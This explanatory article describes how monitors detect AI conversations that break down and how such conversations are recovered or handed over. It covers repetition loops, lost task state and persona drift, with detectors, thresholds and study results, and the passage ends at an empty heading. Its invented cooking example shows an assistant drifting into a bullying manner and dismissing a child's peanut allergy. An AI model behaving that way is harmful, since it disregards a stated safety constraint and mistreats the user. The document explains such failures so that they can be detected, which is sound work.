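# Detecting when an AI conversation has broken down, and recovering it or handing it over

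## What counts as a degenerate conversation, and what a monitor does about it

A conversation with an AI chatbot is in a *degenerate state* when the assistant repeats itself, stops making sense, loses track of the task or moves away from the character its developer gave it, and its next replies are no better. Developers try to catch such states with *monitors*, which are programs or models that score a conversation while it is running. An alarm can lead to a reminder, a return to an earlier point, a fresh start, a stop, or a transfer to another model or a person.

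In an invented example, a father is planning a week of dinners with a supermarket's cooking assistant and mentions early on that his daughter is allergic to peanuts. The first few dinners are fine. For Thursday the assistant suggests lentil curry. He asks for something else, but it suggests lentil curry twice more in slightly different words. When he insists, it suggests noodles in peanut sauce, and he objects. The supermarket wanted the assistant to be patient and plain-spoken, but over the next few replies it sounds more and more like a bullying television chef, and it eventually tells him that serious cooks do not fuss about allergies.

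The curry is an example of a *loop*, which is repetition of text, ideas or actions without progress. The peanut sauce shows that the assistant has lost part of the *task state*, the facts, constraints and goals that the conversation has established and that later replies should respect. The chef is an example of *drift*, a gradual movement of the model's behaviour away from a stated reference. Persona drift is a change in the model's character, and value drift is a change in its standards of conduct. The remark about allergies shows some of both.

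### Why a bad state can last

The language model behind the assistant works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It reads a sequence of tokens and produces the next one, repeating this until the reply is complete. The sequence starts with the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions), followed by the *turns* (the user's and assistant's messages, in order). Many assistants also make *tool calls*, which are requests to outside software such as a stock database, and the results join the same sequence. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. In the simplest set-up, the model has no memory of the conversation beyond what fits in this window.

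Each reply therefore becomes input to the next. By the third time the model suggests lentil curry, the conversation history contains requests for something new that were answered with lentil curry, so suggesting it again is a likely continuation.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives a small formal model of the trap. The user wants one item from a finite set, such as a flight. After each exchange, the assistant adds a constraint to its working state and keeps only the candidates that satisfy every constraint so far. Suppose the user writes "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." This excludes the right flight. Further constraints can only shrink the set, so the flight never returns and every later proposal is wrong. When the user refuses a proposal, the assistant can tell that it made a mistake somewhere, but not which earlier reading to undo.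 Starting again would remove the mistake, but also everything the assistant had understood correctly.

A real model keeps no such strict list and can reverse itself, so the trap is looser in practice. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) puts the looser version as an inequality that holds on average:

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

U is the user's messages so far, and A is the assistant's earlier replies. When the user reveals a task bit by bit, the assistant's early replies contain guesses about it, and those guesses keep influencing the answer even after the user has given the information needed to correct them.

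*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify 150 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, and found such pollution in roughly 14% of turns. Most commonly, the chatbot kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had tried to change it. The 14% figure relies on Claude's judgement, and people checked only some of the flagged cases. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models in simulated conversations and found that performance dropped by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once. The models made assumptions early and attempted full solutions too soon, then relied on those solutions.

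Pointing out an error does not always stop it from affecting a model's later answers. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in their context. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. The effect persisted even when the models received outside feedback or successfully checked the earlier attempt themselves.

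Models differ considerably in how much earlier mistakes affect them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as the researchers planted more errors in the earlier turns, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when the entire history was wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether a model keeps to the answers it was sure of once its context contains mistakes. If it does, its accuracy on each problem with the mistakes should correlate with its accuracy without them. With two earlier mistakes in the context, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

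A problem can last without getting steadily worse. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between the word-by-word predictions of three small or mid-sized open models and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. Over conversations of around ten turns, the gap levelled off. In one example, a model with a 130-word limit wrote 170 words, then 160, then 125 after a reminder. The conversations were short and the models are now old, so this is weak evidence about a chat of several hundred turns. It does show that a conversation can be stable and still be failing, as it would be if that model wrote 160 words on every turn.

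### Two tests, and some cases that strain them

A degenerate state is one that defeats the purpose of the conversation and tends to persist unless software or the user intervenes. If the father has to write "stop offering me curry" in capital letters before he gets a new dish, the conversation was in a degenerate state and he repaired it himself.

A single wrong answer does not make a conversation degenerate, because it fails the persistence test. For example, the assistant might give a father the wrong oven temperature, then correct it in the next reply when he questions it. The conversation would count as degenerate if the assistant instead based its next four recipes on the wrong temperature.

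Any monitor that compares the latest message with the first can mistake a deliberate change of subject for a lost task. The task is whatever the user currently wants, so if the father now wants to talk about football, that is the task. A monitor can also mistake useful repetition for a breakdown. A coding assistant that makes the same edit in fifty files issues fifty nearly identical tool calls, each of which moves the work forward.

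A degenerate state is a condition of the conversation, so a user's attack does not count as one by itself. An attempt to talk the model out of its rules may fail and leave the conversation unharmed. If it works and the model's conduct stays altered, the result is value drift, whatever the cause. A user's distress is not a degenerate state either. A bereaved person may write short, repetitive, despairing messages to an assistant that is answering well. That person may need other help, but the conversation is healthy, and a monitor that classified the grief as breakdown would interrupt it at a bad moment.

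Role-play is harder to judge because a user who asks for a cruel villain changes the reference, within the developer's limits. Cruel lines from the villain then show that the task is going well. The conversation has a problem if the assistant keeps the villain's manner after the user steps out of the story. Repeating a mantra a hundred times at a user's request will set off almost any detector of repeated text, even though the assistant is doing what the user wants. In that case, the useful evidence is whether the assistant stops when asked.

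It is unclear whether a long brainstorming session counts as degenerate once it becomes repetitive. Somewhere between the twentieth and the sixtieth name for a café, the suggestions start repeating earlier ideas in new words, but the user may still be enjoying the session.

People disagree about such cases even when they are given labels to choose from. Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, in *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge* (2016), define breakdown as when users "cannot proceed with the conversation". They had 30 people label each chatbot utterance as a breakdown, a possible breakdown or neither. Agreement was 0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and merging the two breakdown labels raised it only to 0.27. Because people supply a monitor's correct answers, the monitor can't be much more certain than they are.

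### Signal, alarm, response

Every system of this kind has three parts. The *signal* is the quantity the monitor measures, such as the number of repeated tool calls or the *perplexity* of a text, which is how surprising the text is to a language model (1 means fully predictable). Other monitors compare *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings lie close together. Some read the model's internal activations, and others ask a *judge*, a second language model, for an assessment. The *alarm* is the decision to act, made when a score crosses a threshold. The *response* is what happens next.

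Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, built a system in which the parts are easy to see. It watches conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains. On every turn it computes five numbers from the assistant's record of what the user wants:

- how many details keep changing, such as a price range that goes from cheap to expensive and back
- what share of the required details the record contains
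- how many contradictions have occurred
- how fast new details are arriving
- how many topics have come up

A small neural network combines these with the text of the record to estimate the probability that the conversation will fail. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds 0.7788, a threshold the researchers chose on separate data to keep false alarms at or below 15%. It then responds with a recovery message, which they have tried only on recorded dialogues.

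At that threshold the system caught 54% of failing dialogues and raised an alarm on 14.1% of successful ones. A threshold of 0.1 caught every failure in the development data but also flagged every healthy dialogue. Some of the false alarms came from conversations that recovered after real confusion. These were never degenerate by the persistence test, but a monitor running during the conversation has no access to its outcome.

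A monitor can also respond before the user notices anything. In *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (Ghassel, Li and Zhu, 2025), a small model checks each draft reply. If it predicts a breakdown with enough confidence, a larger model writes a replacement, which the small model also checks.

### Counting the errors

AT&T's "How May I Help You", an early telephone system, answered live customer calls. Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues trained a monitor to predict from the first two exchanges whether a call would be problematic (*Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*, 2011; work first published in a journal in 2002). A call counted as problematic if the customer hung up, a human agent took over, or the system carried out the wrong task.

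| Outcome of the call | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic | 142 | 143 | 285 |
| Successful | 34 | 548 | 582 |
| Total | 176 | 691 | 867 |

The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of failures that set off an alarm, here 142 of 285, or 50%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of healthy calls that set one off, here 34 of 582, or 5.8%. Much of the literature calls these false alarms false positives. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 142 of 176, or 81%. Accuracy is less informative. The monitor classified 80% of calls correctly, but a rule that never raised an alarm would have classified 67% correctly.

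Precision depends on how common failure is. A third of these calls were problematic, but if only one in a hundred had been, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have given a precision of about 8%. It also matters whether false alarms are counted per message or per conversation. A long conversation gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm, so the rate per message can be far lower than the rate per conversation.

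The monitor flagged 64% of the calls that ended in a hang-up but only 31% of those in which the system completed the wrong task. In the wrong-task calls, the system had no sign of a problem. When the researchers retrained the monitor on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls, it caught 79% of the wrong-task calls but also falsely flagged 39% of the successful ones. The labels were also noisy because, as the researchers note, a caller may hang up for an unrelated reason, such as a child starting to cry.

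*AUROC* measures the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing case scores above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nourbakhsh and colleagues reached 0.741 when their system read a correct record of the user's wishes. The figure was 0.617 when a model produced the record, as it would in real use, and 0.494 on one unfamiliar dataset.

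### Where the ideas came from

In the 1990s researchers mostly graded dialogues after they had ended. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a single score for telephone systems:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

The term κ measures how well the system and the user exchanged the information the task required, corrected for chance. Each cᵢ measures something to be minimized, such as the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings, and N puts all the quantities on a common scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression that predicts users' satisfaction ratings. In the paper's made-up example, a train-timetable system that confirmed every detail separately had a higher κ than its rival (0.83 against 0.66) but needed 27 repair utterances per dialogue against 10. Repairs weighed about twice as much as κ in that data, so the system with the lower κ scored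 better overall. The method requires knowing what information each user was supposed to obtain, so it suits laboratory tests better than live calls.

Monitoring during the conversation soon followed. In *Is This Conversation on Track?*, Carpenter, Jin and colleagues (2001) estimated the likelihood of misunderstanding at each utterance to avoid breakdowns. The AT&T predictor was meant for deciding when to transfer a caller to a person.

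The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, which Higashinaka and colleagues held in October 2015 and described the following year, moved the problem to open-ended chat in Japanese. In one example, the chatbot says it is nice to go shopping alone, and two turns later says it is fun to go shopping with somebody. Six teams took part. The best F-measure, an average of precision and detection rate that drops when either is low, was 0.798 for definite and possible breakdowns together and 0.468 for definite breakdowns alone. The higher score was easier to reach because annotators had labeled 63% of the test utterances as definite or possible breakdowns.

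Language models later did better on a successor to that data. Ghassel and colleagues report 85.5% accuracy in English, compared with an earlier best of 77.9%, but they ran the winning prompts on only a tenth of the data. The best result on all of the data was 84.0%. In all these versions, the task is to judge one utterance in its context, not to predict whether the trouble will last.

The automatic cut-off comes from software engineering, which borrowed it from the electrical circuit breaker (Brooker, 2022). Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with making the pattern popular. One program often depends on another across a network, and if the second stops answering, waiting calls pile up and the failure spreads. A circuit breaker sits between them. While *closed*, it lets calls through and counts failures. When the count reaches a threshold, five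 in Fowler's sample code, the breaker becomes *open* and refuses every call at once. After a set interval it becomes *half-open* and lets a trial call through. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and restarts the wait if it fails. Fowler adds that some errors are normal and should not trip the breaker, and that staff should be able to trip or reset it by hand.

The count, the threshold and the refusal are easy to apply to conversations, but the waiting period is not. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains that the timer gives the system time to fix whatever caused the failure, and an overloaded server may well recover while nobody is calling it. The three lentil curries will still be in the context after an hour's pause, so a trial reply is unlikely to go better unless something has first changed what the model reads.

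## Loops: repeated text and repeated actions

Loops come in four kinds: identical text, identical tool calls, alternation between two actions, and paraphrase without progress. The first two can be detected by checking whether each step exactly matches the previous one. Detecting alternation requires checking earlier steps too, and detecting paraphrase requires some measure of similarity in meaning.

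### Four kinds of loop

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a language model repeating identical text while continuing a passage about a crater on the Moon. After one sensible sentence, the model writes that the South Crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, and it repeats that sentence for the rest of the passage.

Repeated identical tool calls mostly affect *agents*, models that carry out a task through a series of tool calls. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, describe an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server but did not mark the result as visited, so when it ran the same search twice more, it received the same coordinates. They define a loop as a repeated call with the same arguments and the same result. The small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of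 its runs on CodeGym, a set of tool-using tasks. Across six models whose histories the researchers had shortened, an average of 59.5% of runs with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without them. Hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, so the difference does not measure how many failures the loops caused.

An agent stuck alternating between two actions might read a file, run the tests, read the same file and run the tests again. The cycle can also be longer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) observed a small reasoning model counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again.

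Models often rephrase the same point without making progress before they start repeating identical text. On another problem, the same model kept re-deriving one fact about two-letter words, then got stuck repeating a single statement about it. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found this order more generally. They grouped a model's sentences by its internal activations and found that the reasoning cycled through the same few groups while the wording was still changing.

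Faults in the surrounding program cause some agent loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 such faults in 47 of 6,549 agent projects. In one fault, the program keeps requesting a plan from the model until it receives one it can read, with no limit on attempts.

### Why loops persist

Each copy of a phrase in a model's context makes another copy more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this by repeating a sentence such as "I love oranges" in the context and recording the probability of each token in the next copy. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the token probabilities had risen. They kept rising with further copies until they reached a ceiling. The rise was faster for ordinary sentences than for strings of random words. This makes a model's own output especially prone to the effect, because it consists largely of text to which the model assigns high probability.

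That model was small, but *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the effect in every model it tested from two larger families, and *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) again found that the probabilities of repeated tokens quickly saturate. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) also found the effect in speech models that listen and talk at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple" into the context, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

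Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not how it starts. Pipis and colleagues suggest that models fall back on an easy, circular step when the useful one is hard to find. They trained a small model on walks through a branching graph. At the junction, the training walks took the correct branch with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. A model that cannot tell five branches apart gives each of them 0.7 / 5 = 0.14, which is less than the 0.3 for returning to the start. If it always takes the most probable move, it returns every time.

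Developers can reduce looping by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model chooses less probable tokens. However, this does not teach the model which branch is right. In the graph task, walks at temperature 1 were still about 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, looked for the cause inside the model. An *attention head* is a component that decides how much weight each earlier token should have in predicting the next one. During a loop, some heads concentrate on a short stretch of repeated text at the end. The software that runs the model can make this worse because it stores the results of earlier computations in the *KV cache* and deletes some entries when memory is short. One common method, H2O, keeps the entries for tokens that have received the most attention. In a loop those are the repeated tokens,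 so H2O deletes the entries for the varied text that might have led the model to write something else.

Their benchmark, LoopBench, consists of prompts designed to cause loops. Some require structured data from long news articles, and others require the model to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly. A run counts as a loop if at most 20% of its tokens are distinct, it compresses to at most 12% of its original size, and it almost reaches the 2,500-token limit. The table gives the share of runs that looped. Every method except the full cache was limited to 1,024 tokens.

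| Cache method | Data extraction, both models | Repeated drafting, Qwen3-1.7B | Repeated drafting, Llama3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 100% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| StreamingLLM (keeps the first and latest tokens) | 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| H2O (keeps the most-attended tokens) | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| LoopGuard (removes the repeated ending) | 1.3–1.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The evidence for amplification is modest. H2O raised the loop rate by five or six percentage points on the drafting task, but StreamingLLM, which ignores attention scores, raised it by almost four, so much of the increase may come from the small cache itself. The drop under LoopGuard is far larger and supports the idea that the repeated ending keeps the loop going. The models were tiny and the prompts were chosen to break them, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary conversations.

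An unrelated benchmark with the same name, by Duan, Pang and colleagues, contains 700 long calculations and puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on about 5–7% of its tasks but on none of the problems in two standard test sets.

Repeated tool calls work differently, because a model is usually less likely to repeat a call when its context includes a record of the earlier one. Qwen3-8B repeated its latest call 3.3% of the time when Chen and colleagues left the call and its result in the history, and 48.8% of the time when they deleted them. Summarising the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens likewise raised the share of looping runs from 29.0% to 57.3%. Missing records are only part of the cause, though, because in a quarter of the summarised runs the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word.

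### Exact detectors

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram detector counts how often each n-gram occurs and flags the text when any count reaches a threshold. Pipis and colleagues classify a response as looping if any 30-gram appears at least 20 times.

A smaller case is easy to work by hand. Suppose the cooking assistant writes "try the lentil curry" three times in a row, and the detector uses 3-grams of words with a threshold of three. The twelve words contain ten 3-grams:

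- "try the lentil" occurs three times
- "the lentil curry" occurs three times
- "lentil curry try" occurs twice
- "curry try the" occurs twice

The alarm comes at the eleventh word, which completes the third "try the lentil".

Storing every n-gram of a long conversation takes memory, so many detectors store hashes instead. A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a piece of text. Identical pieces always give the same code, and different pieces almost never do. A detector for repeated text can work as follows:

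1. Take the latest chunk of text, for example 50 characters, and compute its hash.
2. Count how often that hash occurs in a *sliding window*, a list of the most recent hashes.
3. Raise an alarm if the count reaches the threshold.
4. Add the hash to the window, drop the oldest one, move forward by one character and repeat.

The small step matters because if the detector moved forward 50 characters at a time, a repeated 45-character sentence would start at a different place in each chunk, and no hash would recur for 450 characters.

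To detect repeated tool calls, software can hash each tool's name and arguments together. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes how the coding agent OpenDev does this. OpenDev keeps the hashes of the last 20 calls. If one appears three times, it skips the call and inserts a warning into the conversation. If the same call recurs, it pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Products such as Gemini CLI and Cursor also have loop breakers.

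The rule catches alternation, because the copies need not be adjacent:

| Step | Tool call | Times in window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_file("menu.txt") | 1 |
| 2 | run_tests() | 1 |
| 3 | read_file("menu.txt") | 2 |
| 4 | run_tests() | 2 |
| 5 | read_file("menu.txt") | 3, alarm |

Other rules give different results for the same five steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a formula that flags a loop as soon as any hash recurs within the window, which happens here at step 3. According to Chen and colleagues, the agent software OpenHands flags a loop only after the same action has returned the same result four times in a row, so it would never detect this alternation.

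The OpenDev rule can also interrupt good work. Programmers normally edit and test repeatedly, and the third run_tests() triggers the alarm even if each edit has fixed something. Including the result in the comparison, as Chen and colleagues do, helps when the test output changes, but not when two different edits leave the same error message. *TIDE* (2026) instead compares states of the environment, looking for agents that return to exactly the same state and then repeat the same cycle. Each edit to the file creates a new state, so this check doesn't flag the programmer's routine. The check needs a full view of the environment, which is easier to get in a test than on the open web.

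Hashing can miss a loop when the repeats differ slightly in form. DeepEval's *Agent Loop Detection*, a published metric for agent runs, sorts the arguments before hashing so that their order does not matter. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) removes list markers, capital letters and extra spaces, then looks for four identical lines in a row.

No such clean-up catches "Search for Paris weather" followed by "Look up the forecast in Paris", which is DeepEval's own example of a miss. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) compares embeddings of successive drafts:

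dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

Here eₜ is the embedding of draft t, and cos is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A distance near zero means the new draft has nearly the same meaning as the last. The distance can be near zero even when the writer has made progress, for example by correcting one wrong number in a long report. Comparing only consecutive drafts also misses a writer that alternates between two versions.

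Detecting a repeated call is easier than getting the model to propose a different one. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that refused exact duplicates and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, against 69.8% without the blocker. A message can work better when the model has already finished its task. In *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for genetic data kept repeating a call after completing its task, and an instruction to summarise its work stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases.

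### Perplexity and entropy

Hashes compare one piece of text with another, whereas perplexity requires only the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

If every token has probability 0.98, the average of −ln p is 0.020 and the perplexity is 1.02. The model is almost certain of each token, as it is when copying a sentence for the tenth time. If every token has probability 0.2, the average is 1.61 and the perplexity is 5, as if the model were choosing among five equally likely tokens each time. A perplexity far above the usual level for a model and task suggests garbled text, because few of the tokens follow from what came before.

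*Entropy* measures the same kind of uncertainty before the model has chosen a token:

H = −Σ p(w) · ln p(w)

The sum covers every candidate token w. Entropy is 1.61 when five candidates are equally likely, and about 0.10 when there are two candidates with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Duan, Pang and colleagues saw entropy fall abruptly towards zero when a loop began.

A fixed cutoff for predictability fails because plenty of normal text is predictable. When a model correctly quotes a famous speech, it gives each word a probability of nearly 1. Code is full of closing brackets and recurring names, and list entries often share a format. A cutoff strict enough to catch loops early will flag some of this text, and a looser one will miss the start of a loop. Text can also be surprising without being garbled, as with an invented surname or an unusual line of poetry.

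When Xu, Wu and colleagues had LoopGuard act solely on a confidence signal, long streaks of high-probability tokens, 35.4% of runs still looped and 21.2% of its interventions came too early. The full version requires two out of three signs (few distinct words, high compressibility and high confidence), along with evidence that the repetition is continuing. It left 1.3% of runs looping, and 1.7% of its interventions came too early.

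Repetition counts have the same weakness. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) found that recurring n-grams covered more than 60% of even correct answers to maths problems, so they measured only blocks that repeat back to back. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka similarly warns that settings that penalise repeated tokens can damage code, quotations and names such as "New York".

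Ettifouri and colleagues also explain why one signal misses loops. The signal is a running sum of ln p + H, where p is the probability of the chosen token and H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. For each token, ln p + H compares the chosen token's log probability with the average for the model's choices. In a confident loop, p is close to 1, so ln p and H are both close to 0 and the sum hardly changes. On artificial token streams, a monitor based on this sum raised an alarm on 63% of healthy streams but only 42% of confident loops.

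### Whether entropy falls before a loop begins

A monitor that predicted a loop could act before the repetitions filled the context. Duan, Shieh and colleagues report in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* that such prediction is possible for agents that work through a command line. They calculate *action entropy* from the token probabilities of each action. In runs that end in a loop, action entropy drifts away from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition starts.

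Their monitor uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare a sliding window of recent values with baseline values from runs that did not loop. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts how often the recent one is higher. Suppose the recent values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the baseline values are 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The recent value is higher in only one of the twelve pairs (0.5 against 0.4), whereas about six would be expected if nothing had changed. Because the test uses only the order of the values, a single extreme action cannot dominate the result. The test assumes independent observations, but successive actions in one run are not independent, so the result is better read as a score than as an exact probability.

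The researchers then tried two responses. *Adaptive temperature* makes the agent's choices more random when the risk of a loop is high, and summarisation replaces the history with a shorter account of it.

| Model | Loop rate, no intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature removed about 40% of the loops in the larger model but only 14% in the smaller one. The researchers still prefer summarisation for strong models because it better preserves their accuracy. Most loops persisted under either treatment, so an early warning is less useful than it first appears unless it leads to a better response.

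Chen and colleagues found that summarisation made loops much more common. The two results are compatible if the timing and content of the summary matter. A summary written when a loop seems about to start can remove a repetitive history, but one written every few thousand tokens can also erase the record of what the agent has already done.

The evidence for early warning is weaker inside a single answer. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, with thresholds set to raise false alarms on about 5% of healthy responses. Entropy and repeated n-grams warned of a loop in advance little more often than random alarms did. Probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, did better. On two of the models they usually fired before the loop, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens, but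 on the third they mostly fired after it had begun. Duan, Pang and colleagues also used activations and detected 64–76% of loops in advance, but with false alarms on 24–34% of healthy responses.

Entropy may have done so much worse on single answers because a decline over hundreds of turns can't develop in one answer. Entropy also depends on the software around the model. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), entropy fell as one agent program made more tool calls, but with the same model in another program, it peaked partway through runs that gave wrong answers. A baseline therefore has to come from the same set-up that will be monitored.

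Token probabilities may also add nothing to a monitor that has other information. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) found that removing them left detection essentially unchanged. That monitor also uses the agent's actions and the content of its output, and a repeated action is obvious in both. The loops in its main tests were also artificially started at a chosen step, so there was no long decline beforehand for entropy to reveal. Token probabilities can therefore still be useful for predicting a loop even if they are redundant for recognising one. If a model's provider does not disclose them, a developer can still detect loops from the tool calls and their results, but loses this possible early warning.

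## Incoherence and loss of the task

A monitor can find a loop by comparing new messages with earlier ones, but other breakdowns involve no repetition. In *local incoherence*, a reply does not fit the latest message. In *loss of the task state*, every reply reads well and fits the message before it, but the replies no longer reflect facts and constraints from earlier in the conversation.

If the father asks how long to boil rice and the cooking assistant lists the supermarket's opening hours, the reply is locally incoherent, and he will notice at once. But if he asks for a quick noodle dish and gets a well-written recipe with peanut sauce, the exchange looks fine to anyone who has not read about the allergy, and he may not notice the problem until he is cooking.

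Incoherence and loss of the task can be hard to tell apart when a message depends on the task for its meaning. An assistant can answer "And for Friday?" properly only if it knows that it is planning dinners, so if it has lost the task, its reply may also make no sense.

### Embedding signals

Embeddings can measure whether a conversation is still about the same subject. The usual comparison is *cosine similarity*:

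cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, a program multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds the results. It then divides by the lengths of the embeddings, so that only their directions count. The similarity is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A monitor can compare each new reply with:

- the previous reply, to detect an abrupt jump
- the opening request, to detect slow movement away from the task
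- a running average of everything so far, which reduces the influence of any single message

The invented embeddings below each have three numbers, which stand roughly for cooking, shopping and football. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, most of them without such a clear meaning.

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to previous text | To opening request | To running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
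| Request for a week of peanut-free dinners | (1, 0, 0) | – | – | – |
| Recipe for tomato soup | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Shopping list for the soup | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Next reply, version A: a football result | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Next reply, version B: noodles in peanut sauce | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

All the embeddings have length 1, so the similarity between the shopping list and the soup recipe is their dot product, 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.94. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when a similarity falls below 0.5. The football result sets off an alarm on all three comparisons, even if the father had asked for it, while the peanut noodles set off none. Changing the threshold does not help, because the noodles score at least as high as the harmless shopping list on every comparison.

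Comparing each reply with the user's latest message would remove the false alarm about football, since the question and the answer share a subject. It would also catch the opening hours. The peanut noodles would still pass, because they answer a request for noodles.

Embeddings reflect the subject of a text much better than what the text asserts about it. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), similarity scores depend mainly on topic and do not reflect negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two nearly identical sentences about grant funding that may become available. The score rose to 0.98 when one sentence was changed to its opposite.

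Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could tell texts apart by their numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that similarity between numbers depends more on shared digits than on how close the values are. An embedding model could therefore rate an oven temperature of 1,800 degrees as very similar to one of 180.

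Typical similarity values also depend on the kind of conversation. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), where the tone of the replies changes but their meaning should not, similarity averaged 0.899 between neighbouring replies and 0.890 with the initial reply. A threshold of 0.8 might suit those conversations, but it would interrupt a user who moves from recipes to football and back.

### Whether embedding distance predicts failure

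*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) tested whether embedding distance could warn of wrong answers. Nine models first answered a question correctly, then faced up to eight follow-up messages that pressed them to change the answer. A large jump in meaning between consecutive user messages was associated with a higher risk of failure.

Greater total distance covered by the messages was associated with a lower risk of failure, which the researchers attribute to models adapting. The association could also arise because a conversation has to last to accumulate distance. The researchers also report that conversations in the top quarter for total distance failed early, so the protective effect is doubtful.

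The researchers turned their best statistical model into a monitor. If S(t) is the estimated chance that the answers stay correct beyond turn t, the risk of failure in the next two turns is:

risk = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

For example, if the chance is 0.8 for turn 3 and 0.6 for turn 5, the risk at turn 3 is 0.25. On recorded conversations, this monitor raised an alarm before the error in 76% of failing conversations and in 19% of those that stayed correct. A plain threshold on distance flagged 62% of the failing conversations and 32% of the correct ones. The statistical model also included the subject, the difficulty and which language model was answering, so some of the improvement may come from these.

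Correlations between such signals and failure are easy to overstate because neighbouring turns resemble each other. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) compared 66 turn-by-turn measures with labels for manipulation in 202 conversations. When Schessl treated every turn as independent, 65 associations looked significant, but 30 of them failed a test that allowed for dependence between turns. Running totals are especially prone to such false associations, since each value contains nearly all of the previous one. One user supplied 79% of the data, so the exact share of associations that failed may not hold elsewhere.

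### Scores for the whole exchange

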